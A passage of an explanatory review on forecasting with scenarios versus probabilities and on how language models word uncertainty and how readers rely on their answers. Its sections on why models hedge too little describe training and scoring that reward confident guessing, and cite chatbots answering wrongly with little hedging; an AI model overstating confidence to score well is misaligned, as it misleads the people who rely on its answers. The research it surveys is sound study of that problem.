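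Taylor said in the speech that a forecast made in the traditional way would have fallen between Scenarios A and B. Bank staff had set the energy prices in Scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by options markets, so the Bank had a rough idea of how extreme that scenario was. The April report did mention that Scenario C's first-year energy prices were in the "upper tail" of market expectations, but a reader could easily have missed what that implied.

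In the Bank's three published scenarios, energy prices and second-round effects got worse together, so readers could not tell how much of the extra inflation came from each. Taylor's speech charted all nine combinations of the three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effects. The charts suggest that energy prices account for most of the differences in the first year and that second-round effects matter more in the second and third.

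### Checking that the scenarios cover the risks

In July 2026, Brignone, Goel and colleagues at the Bank published *Making scenarios add up*, which gives a way to test whether a set of scenarios leaves a gap. They began with a reference distribution that represents the overall risks. For inflation a year ahead, they used a survey in which UK firms give probabilities. They turned each of three scenarios into a spread of possible outcomes around its path, mixed the spreads, and looked for the weights that made the mixture most like the reference.

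The best-matching mixture gave nearly two-thirds of the weight to Scenario B, one-third to Scenario C and almost none to Scenario A. It covered 99% of the risks in each part of the reference distribution examined, meaning that an outcome drawn at random from that part would look consistent with the mixture 99 times out of 100. Without Scenario C, coverage fell to 87–89%.

These results support the need for Scenario C but not for A or B, although the staff concluded that all three were needed. A scenario with almost no weight adds almost nothing to the match. Scenarios A and B had similar inflation a year ahead, so B could probably replace A. Publishing both might still be worthwhile because they include different accounts of household spending and diverge later.

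The weights measure agreement with one group's beliefs, not the probability that each scenario will happen, and Brignone and colleagues note that policymakers may prefer other weights. If firms overlook a risk, the test won't reveal that the scenarios omit it. Still, the weights show how close a set of scenarios comes to implying a central forecast. If the mixture's components are centred on the published paths, its average for the second quarter of 2027 is about 4%, well above Scenario B.

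The central forecast returned later that month in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for July 2026, along with fan charts and two scenarios, one "milder" and one "adverse", which the Bank chose partly with the new method. The Bank expected inflation to reach 3.2% around the end of the year and then fall. But energy prices rose again, and the November report forecast that inflation would reach about 5% in mid-2027. The committee raised its rate to 4%. The November report also included a central forecast and fan charts, but its two scenarios were one for higher inflation and one for weaker demand.

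Inflation in mid-2027 is still unknown, but the November forecast of 5% is within the range of April's scenarios and closer to Scenario C than to B. The scenarios therefore prepared readers for the Bank's current forecast better than July's central path did. But a reader who assumed Scenario B was the most likely because it was in the middle would have expected inflation of only 3.2%.

That mistake seems a real danger. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, has warned that people tend to assume the middle scenario is central when there is an odd number of them. Taylor, who reports the warning, suggests varying the number of scenarios and adding some guidance on probabilities. But Lempert and colleagues cite research published between 1985 and 2017 to support the view that scenarios without probabilities help people consider a wider range of futures, including unwelcome ones.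 Both could be true, since the same reader may take a 6% inflation rate more seriously after seeing Scenario C and still plan for Scenario B. However, Goodhart's warning is an experienced observer's impression, and the Bank's reports don't measure what readers concluded.

### Whether to always give a number

Some forecasters argue that an adviser should always give a probability, because every decision implies one. In the original fishery example, with two futures, suppose the manager wants the highest average profit. Keeping catches unchanged is best if the chance that a depleted stock won't recover is below about 11%. Waiting for the survey is best if the chance is between that and 60%, and cutting now is best if it is higher. A manager who cuts now is therefore acting as if the chance were above 60%. These forecasters think it would be better to say so, because other people could then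 challenge the figure.

Defenders of scenarios can reply that the manager's decision implies only a range of probabilities. A manager who waits for the survey could believe anything from 11% to 60%, and one who is trying to avoid the largest regret may not be using a probability at all. On this view, an expert who says "35%" gives a more precise number than anyone can justify or the manager needs.

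Both sides could accept an adviser who reports the thresholds. Experts who can't agree whether the chance is 20% or 50% might well agree that it is between 11% and 60%, and the manager then knows what to do. If their estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, the manager knows that the disagreement matters and may want to pay for research to resolve it. This works best with a few options and one disputed quantity. With ten disputed quantities, the thresholds depend on one another and become too complicated to explain.

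Another argument for numbers is that nobody can score vague words. "Inflation could rise sharply" is consistent with any outcome, so a forecaster who writes only such sentences can never build a good or bad record. This is an especially serious problem for AI systems, because developers rely on scores to train and compare them. Probability ranges don't fully solve it. Singh and colleagues proved that no fixed score gives a forecaster a reason to report such a range honestly.

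Scenarios can still be partly checked, however. Dhami and colleagues suggest using them to assess earlier judgements as new data arrive. In the April scenarios, for example, Scenario A had oil falling towards $80 a barrel in late October, but it actually cost about $108, so that part of the scenario failed. The Bank still saw only limited evidence of the second-round effects that made Scenario C so severe. Readers can therefore test each scenario's assumptions and the links between them. They can't test whether the forecaster took Scenario C too seriously or not seriously enough, because the forecaster never said how likely it was.

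### What a percentage can leave out

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, object to numbers for a different reason. They argue that when AI systems advise doctors, teachers and lawyers, some of the uncertainty is about how to interpret a situation. For example, a doctor may see a patient who keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide whether to ask directly, which could put the patient in danger, and what to write in the medical record. More data might help, but reasonable people could still disagree because they weigh the patient's safety, privacy and wishes differently.

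Delacroix and colleagues accept some uses of probability, such as a system reporting a 70% chance of a bacterial infection. They worry that a system that gives confident percentages for whatever it can measure will draw attention away from everything else, and that doctors will gradually lose the habit of noticing it. In the abuse case, they would have the system suggest that the doctor allow more time for the patient's own account. They also want professional groups, not software designers, to decide together how such systems express uncertainty.

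Someone who favors giving probabilities could answer that the example contains ordinary forecasting questions, such as whether the patient is a victim of abuse and whether asking will lead to harm. A rough probability for each would help the doctor, even though neither would settle what the doctor ought to do. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement, but a percentage can't express how much a given harm matters. The fishery manager has the same problem, because no forecast can determine how many fishing jobs are worth giving up to lower the risk to the stock.

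Delacroix and colleagues' worry about attention would remain even if the system labelled every number correctly. The worry concerns how professionals behave, and their paper supports it with argument and examples, not experiments. Researchers could test it by giving doctors the same cases with and without percentages and comparing how often they notice signs of abuse.

Writers on deep uncertainty also worry that if policymakers will act only on an agreed prediction, scientists have a reason to sound more certain than they are, and opponents of a policy have a reason to attack the prediction. Showing that a policy works under several rival predictions can avoid a dispute over which one is right, because people can support the same action without agreeing on the facts.

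### How climate scientists divided the question

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has been divided for more than two decades over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Its 2000 guidance for authors matched words to probability ranges, such as 33% to 67% for "medium confidence". But the team that wrote its emissions scenarios that year refused to say which were most likely, despite pressure from other researchers. The team considered such probabilities misleading, partly because people's expectations about technology and society affect how both develop.

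That last reason is the same problem that people's reactions cause in forecasting epidemics, and conditional forecasts solve part of it. Climate scientists can forecast the temperature for each path of emissions without predicting which path governments will choose. They still have to deal with uncertainty about the climate itself, which doesn't come from people's reactions.

From its fifth assessment onwards, the IPCC used two scales, one for the probability of an outcome and one for confidence in the finding. In its sixth assessment, it also split its sea-level projections in two, according to Lempert and colleagues, most of whom have written for the IPCC. It gave probabilities for the processes that scientists understand at least moderately well, and presented the possible rapid loss of polar ice separately, with estimates of how far the sea might rise and an account of the physical processes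 that could cause it. Planners could use the probabilities for ordinary decisions and test expensive, long-lasting projects against the worse case.

This is more useful than either a single distribution or a set of unranked stories, though it depends on scientists agreeing about which processes they understand. The IPCC also presented its forecasts as a range of dates by which the sea might reach a certain height. Someone planning a sea wall that will fail after a one-metre rise can then see how soon they might need to replace it.

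## How models put uncertainty into words

English speakers tend to say "I'm 80% sure" about things somebody could know and "there's an 80% chance" about things that depend on luck. Climate scientists have a more formal system, with separate scales for the probability of an outcome and the strength of the evidence. Language models have learned these phrases from human writing, but they use them somewhat differently from people, and their hedges only roughly match their uncertainty.

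### "80% sure" and "an 80% chance"

*Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) reports six studies of these phrases. It groups "sure", "confident" and "certain" as confidence statements, and "chance", "likely" and "probability" as likelihood statements. In 965 examples from two years of New York Times articles, speakers used likelihood statements for 71% of future events but only 45% of past ones, which someone could in principle look up. They also used likelihood statements for 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, compared with 51% of those based on intuition or no stated source.

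The researchers then asked 154 students which phrase sounded more natural for events such as their college team reaching a big football game. The students also rated, on seven-point scales, how knowable and how random each event was. Each extra point for knowability made them about three percentage points more likely to choose "sure", and each extra point for randomness made them about two points less likely to. These effects are small. The students' own estimates mattered too: they mostly chose "sure" for events they put above 50% and "chance" for the rest. A speaker's phrase is therefore only a weak clue to the kind of uncertainty involved. (In a smaller study, students who felt more in control of their lives chose "sure" more often, but only for events about themselves.)

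Listeners seem to notice the difference. Another 128 students read pairs of forecasts that gave the same percentage, one with "sure" and one with "chance", and judged which speaker was more likely to have reasoned in a given way. For example, they tended to match "I am 70% sure I'll win the poker tournament" with a player thinking about his own skill, and "a 70% chance" with a player thinking about everyone's skill. In the main analysis, they made the predicted match 7.8 times out of 10, compared with 5 by guessing. Seeing both phrases side by side probably made the contrast more obvious than it would be in a single chatbot answer.

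The phrase can also change how people think. When 374 people completed sentences, they wrote about more knowable events after "I am 60% sure that" than after "I think there is a 60% chance that". In the last study, 299 students estimated whether a friend had worn a cap the day before, based on a hazy memory and on how often he wears one. Students who filled in "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the memory and less to his habits than those who filled in "there is a __% chance". The two groups' average percentages did not differ significantly.

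A model that uses the same phrase for chance and for missing knowledge can mislead people even when its percentages are right. A reader told that the model is "80% sure" a lake will have a toxic bloom next August may think the forecast rests on particular knowledge of that lake, and wait for more research that can't settle the question. A reader told there is "an 80% chance" that an invasive mussel has already reached the lake may treat this as a matter of luck and not order the survey that would give the answer. Many forecasts about ecosystems and economies mix both kinds of uncertainty, so neither phrase alone is enough.

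### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC asks its authors to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Its likelihood scale gives words fixed probability ranges, so "likely" means 66–100%, "very unlikely" means 0–10% and "virtually certain" means 99–100%. Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much scientists agree. Authors should normally give a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high, and they may then leave out the confidence level.

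The likelihood and confidence scales don't correspond exactly to irreducible and reducible uncertainty. A fair coin would be rated "about as likely as not" to land heads, with very high confidence. The collapse of a poorly studied reef might get the same likelihood rating with low confidence, and that rating would reflect ignorance as well as chance. Used together, the scales still show how well supported a probability is, which a percentage alone can't.

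IPCC authors find the scales hard to use consistently. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts working on the panel's reports. Only 16 physical scientists answered the questions about the guidance, and 81% of them said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers who answered. Earlier interviews found that some authors treat confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others see confidence as a separate judgement about the quality of the likelihood estimate.

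The survey also asked for the range of probabilities that a phrase stood for, and checked whether it fell inside the official one.

| Phrase | Experts' ranges that fell inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This is a strict test, since an expert who took "likely" to mean 60–90% would fail it. But the experts' range for "likely" changed with the confidence level, although the official range is the same at every level. With medium confidence, both ends of their range moved towards 50%. The experts were apparently using the confidence level to adjust the probability, which the two scales were meant to prevent. If people who write these reports do this, untrained readers probably do too.

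### What models mean by "likely"

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), an early version of a study published in *npj Complexity* in 2026, compared what probability words mean to people and to models such as GPT-4 and ERNIE-4. Models and people tended to agree about extreme words but less so about the words in between, as one of the researchers explained in Stuff's *Probably doesn't mean the same thing to your AI* (2026). The headline of USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) gives the meaning of "likely" as 80% for models and 65% for people.

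Newer models seem to interpret probability words more like people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn eleven words into numbers, ten times each. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people did and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher numbers for most of the others. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

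The published totals are enough to work out the gap for everyday words. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people. For "probable" and "improbable", the totals are 91 and 84. On average, the models therefore rated these four words between 4 and 5 points higher than people did, which is much less than 15 points. The shift was, if anything, smaller for "likely" and "probable" than for their opposites. The two studies used different human data and prompts as well as different models, so better models may not fully explain the difference.

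An average shift of 5 points would matter little to most readers, because people differ by far more over what probability words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Many readers would misunderstand even a model that matched the human average.

Context may be a bigger problem. Petridis and colleagues tested words in isolation, but they cite an earlier study by Belem and colleagues that tested them in statements. Models had to estimate how probable a person thought a statement was after that person called it "likely" or "unlikely". The models gave higher estimates for statements they treated as true. People made the same mistake, but much less. An AI system that summarises an expert's report could therefore change the probabilities the expert meant, even if it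 kept the expert's words.

### Turning a forecast into two words

A model that explains a forecast has to turn numbers into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on a task much like the climate panel's. Each prompt contained 100 probabilities for an event such as a flood, as if they came from a forecasting system that was unsure of the exact figure. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how firm the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

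The score measured how well the order of a model's words matched the order of the numbers, with 1 as a perfect score. It also fell if a model left some of the words unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always gave the same answer to the same prompt. For uncertainty it scored only 0.37, the best of the nine models, and Gemma3-4B scored lowest at 0.07. Most models chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the numbers were. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

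The low scores for uncertainty are partly due to the test. All of the forecasts were quite precise, with the standard deviation of the probabilities ranging from below 1 to about 7 percentage points. "Completely uncertain" would have been a strange description of any of them, yet the models lost marks for not using it. Under one version of the penalty, a model that used three of the seven words couldn't score above 0.56, however sensibly it chose them. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the probabilities instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The gap between the two tasks is probably real, but smaller than it looks.

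The study also compared the models' likelihood words with the probability ranges that experts attach to them. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, with almost no bias. Most other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to pick words that were too strong. Evidently, how a model interprets a word is a poor guide to when it will use it. The word-to-number tests would suggest that these models sound too cautious, because a model that interprets "likely" as a higher probability than people do should use the word only for higher probabilities.

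### Hedges and internal confidence

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) examined whether models answering in their own words use hedges such as "probably" and "I think" where they are less sure. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the question again several times and counted how many new answers contradicted the sentence. For each hedge, they then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained it.

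A model could give hedges its own meanings. If "perhaps" always went with 90% internal confidence, a user could learn to read it that way. But these meanings changed from one task to another. GPT-5's average confidence for each hedge on one set of questions predicted its confidence in new sentences from the same set to within 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only to within 0.26 for sentences from a different set.

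Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but this seems to be mainly because its internal confidence was much the same whichever hedge it used, which left little to predict. A reader could therefore learn very little from its hedges. Many models did rank their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of this came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all, so a user can learn much more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them.

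Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared models' hedges with the accuracy of their answers. They used average human ratings of 115 words and phrases to score answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. The researchers then estimated a value for each phrase from a model's own record of right and wrong answers. These values worked about as well as methods that need several answers to every question. A developer could publish a table of these values for each model, though Liu and Cohan's results suggest that it would need checking on every new subject.

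Both studies used questions with known answers, and their methods don't apply as well to forecasts. A model that answers "there's a 50% chance of a drought" every time never contradicts itself, so Liu and Cohan's method would assign that answer full confidence. That score is a reasonable measure of how stable the model's estimate is, but it doesn't reflect how uncertain the drought is.

### Words, numbers and "I don't know"

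In experiments by Juanchich and Sirota, in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, participants more often used words to express uncertainty from gaps in their knowledge and numbers to express frequencies. The difference shrank greatly when the words and numbers were equally precise, so words seem to appeal mostly because they are vague. Someone who doesn't know much may reasonably feel that saying "37%" would overstate what they know.

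Models may express uncertainty less reliably in numbers than in words. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave one small model, Qwen3-4B, 450 short puzzles. A typical puzzle says that a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and asks whether it is in the blue one. The right answer is that it might be. On puzzles with no definite answer, the model was wrongly certain 14% of the time when it replied in words and 27% of the time when it could say "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 on 80% of these puzzles.

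The last figure may exaggerate the problem. The prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a model could be quite certain that the answer is "can't tell". The researchers also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and such reasoning has reduced overconfidence in other studies. But *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models*, which covered 80 models, also found that words worked better than stated percentages or the probabilities that models assign to their own text.

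These comparisons don't show that words are the better choice for an adviser on fisheries or inflation. They mostly concern whether a model knows a fact, and they score its words by converting them into numbers that the researchers chose and readers don't have. A percentage is also much easier to check against what happens, and to correct. Kause and colleagues suggest giving the word and its range together, as in "likely (66–100%)", which takes almost no extra effort.

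### Why models hedge too little

In March 2025, journalists at the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the sources. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time. Ulmer and colleagues, who describe the test, report that ChatGPT hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. In their own analysis of five commercial models, the gap between expressed confidence and accuracy was as large as 44 percentage points.

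Models tend to sound firm partly because of how developers train them to be helpful. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers and say which they prefer, and further training makes the preferred kind more common. If raters prefer firm answers to hedged ones and can't easily tell which is right, the model learns to sound firm. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that the preference data used in this training was biased against text that expressed uncertainty. The problem is worse for forecasts, because nobody can know which answer is right when the rater chooses.

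Many tests also encourage guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, and guessing raises its expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Developers who select models by their scores on the usual kind of test therefore favor models that guess.

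Mazzaccara and colleagues found something similar inside Qwen3-4B. They looked for internal features (patterns of activity that can be measured and changed) that made the model write "is" or "might". A small group of features produced the hedges, but no comparable group produced certainty, which seemed to be the default. Suppressing 20 of the hedging features stopped the model from hedging altogether, even in puzzles where it had hedged correctly. Strengthening them corrected 32 of the 34 overconfident answers tested, but had almost no effect on the model's numerical ratings. This is one small model, but it shows how a system can represent the uncertainty in a problem and still fail to express it.

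### Rewarding an honest percentage

Developers can discourage exaggerated confidence with a calibration reward like the one Chandak and colleagues used for forecasting. It gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated probability, so overstating confidence lowers the model's expected score. For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, a model that claims to be 100% sure would score 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6 points, on average, while stating 20% would raise the average to 0.2 − 0.16, or 0.04 points.

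Training of this general kind can have a large effect. After the training by Guo, Gu and colleagues described earlier, a model stated a confidence of 0.5 or lower for about two-thirds of its errors, up from less than a tenth. A user who ignored every answer at or below that level would have avoided most of the trained model's errors but hardly any of the original model's.

Rewarding a model for calibration doesn't teach it to say why it is unsure. A model that gives 50% for a coin toss and 50% for a fact it has only partly learned earns the same expected score for both. Its score wouldn't change if it attributed the first to a gap in its knowledge and the second to chance. To teach the difference, developers would need examples labelled by the source of the uncertainty. These labels are easy to produce for dice and dictionary entries, but for next year's harvest they would depend on someone's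 judgement about what could be known.

### What developers ask for in writing

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a published set of rules for how its models should behave, separated the two kinds of uncertainty. Among the reasons a model might be unsure, it listed the inherent unpredictability of some events, such as stock market movements, separately from limits to the model's own knowledge. It also roughly ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong.

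That ranking suits questions of fact better than forecasts. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been as good as anyone could make. A more confident forecast that happened to come true would not have been better. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks for calibration, which does apply to forecasts. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without telling the user whether more information would help.

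## How readers misread confident answers

An accurately worded answer helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Researchers have tested this by showing people AI answers worded with varying confidence and asking them to judge the answers or act on them. Most of these experiments measure reliance, which is how far a person's decision follows the advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer because they have no better source.

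### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how 301 people in the United States judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now long out of date. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but did not show it to the participants.

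The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped the answers by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If readers' confidence in a group of answers averaged 90% and 60% of those answers were correct, the difference for that group would be 0.30.

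The discrimination gap is the model's discrimination score minus the readers' score. The score measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
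| Calibration error: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers overestimated how many answers were right. For GPT-4o it was only 0.02. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models, and readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

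The choice of questions may have inflated the calibration gap. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o answered 85% of a larger sample correctly but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 63% to 55%. A reader who expected a model to do as well as usual would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, which depends on telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

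Longer explanations made people more confident in answers but no better at judging whether they were correct. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" about nine. Across the three models, confidence rose with each increase in length, but discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, with no sign of a real difference.

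To test better wording, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. They then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's confidence. This narrowed both gaps, as the table shows, but the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to give the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was 0.203 and their discrimination 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations, but by a smaller margin.

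Matched wording did not help people choose better answers, however. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but usually didn't know a better one. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### "I'm not sure, but"

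A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory, and let everyone search the web. One group had no AI system. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The first of these three groups saw no hedges. In the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

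People who saw no hedges got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 72.8% for those who saw first-person hedges and 67.9% for those who saw impersonal ones. The result for impersonal hedges was not significantly different from either of the others. The study therefore shows that first-person hedges helped, but not that they helped more than impersonal ones. However, people in the first-person group were less willing to use the system than those in the other two AI groups.

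Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges could still raise accuracy because the system was so poor that almost anything that made people rely on it less was likely to help. People without the system got 74.2% right, mostly by searching the web.

A more accurate system might give the opposite result. First-person hedges lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the system was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, random first-person hedges would lower overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the system was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when it was wrong, so their threshold would be about 57%. These thresholds are rough because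 they rest on an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

The wording also affected how people explained the system's uncertainty. When asked about it, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). An adviser that says "I'm not sure" about something nobody can know may therefore lead people to look for a better adviser.

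### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that described its confidence as high, medium or low. The advice was right on half the puzzles. On eight puzzles, the system expressed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, which the researchers called calibrated. On seven it did the reverse, and on five it expressed medium confidence.

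Advice with a calibrated confidence label raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over people's first answers, compared with 2 points for advice with a miscalibrated label. People were more likely to abandon a right answer when wrong advice came with high confidence. When right advice came with low confidence, people whose first answer was wrong rejected the advice much more often than they accepted it.

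Fregosi and colleagues used "calibrated" in an unusual sense, counting any wrong answer given with high confidence as miscalibrated. They were testing discrimination rather than calibration, and the 20-point gain came from labels that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment also didn't compare a good system with a bad one. Everyone saw both kinds of label, which pointed the right way on 8 of 15 puzzles, so nobody could have learned to trust or ignore them. The two kinds appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the result. The safest conclusion is that people follow confidence labels and do well or badly depending on whether the labels are right.

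People rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), but confidence made a much larger difference (2.48 for high confidence against 1.87 for low). Developers who choose wording by asking users what they find useful may therefore favour systems that sound sure.

Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerating an AI system's confidence sometimes improved people's decisions. This could happen when people would otherwise give good advice too little weight. But someone weighing a risk against a cost needs the actual probability, and an exaggerated one could lead them to pay for protection they don't need.

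### Marking the doubtful words

A long answer can contain both solid facts and guesses, so a single label may not show which parts are uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays on 192 people, nearly all with a college degree. The task resembled Kim and colleagues' experiment, with eight hard medical questions and an AI system that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw doubtful words shaded red, and a fourth saw a diagram of the claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

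Shading individual words made people agree with the system more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for the group with no uncertainty information. Agreement rose whether the system was right or wrong. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

The diagram reduced outside checking. People shown the diagram clicked on a source for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They didn't agree with the system more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a form of checking. One of them saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

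None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%. The drop in checking made no measurable difference to accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard that checking often failed. It could do more harm where a quick look at a source would reveal the mistake. The system's uncertainty scores may also have been inaccurate, since the researchers deliberately didn't select answers with accurate scores. Each level of detail had its own format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of detail from the effects of the bar, the colours and the diagram.

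*U-Lens* (2026) points out that readers who find several doubtful passages in a long answer still have to decide which ones matter for their task and what to do about them.

### Less reliance on good and bad advice alike

A warning that lowers reliance on every answer can do as much harm as good. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate how many beans were in two jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. Some people saw the advice as written. Others saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, with its uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance without the answer.

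These changes reduced people's reliance on bad advice, but generally reduced their reliance on good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to choose between their own answer and the model's, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. Leaving out the answer made people better at sticking with their own judgement, but they took much longer. People's confidence tended to rise more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice. Each person answered only four questions, so the study provides little evidence about how people would adjust over weeks of use.

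### The same hedge in another language

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese for *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. The participants saw hard geography questions, half of them in English, and only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on that answer or look it up themselves.

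People relied on emphatic openings such as "I'm 100% sure it is" 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to include such phrases, most of those it used in Japanese were weak, as is usual in that language. But readers evidently allow for this, so a literal translation of an English hedge can lose much of its effect.

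Readers tended to rely even more on plain answers with no expression of certainty than on emphatic ones. An adviser that leaves out its uncertainty to save space is therefore likely to sound confident.

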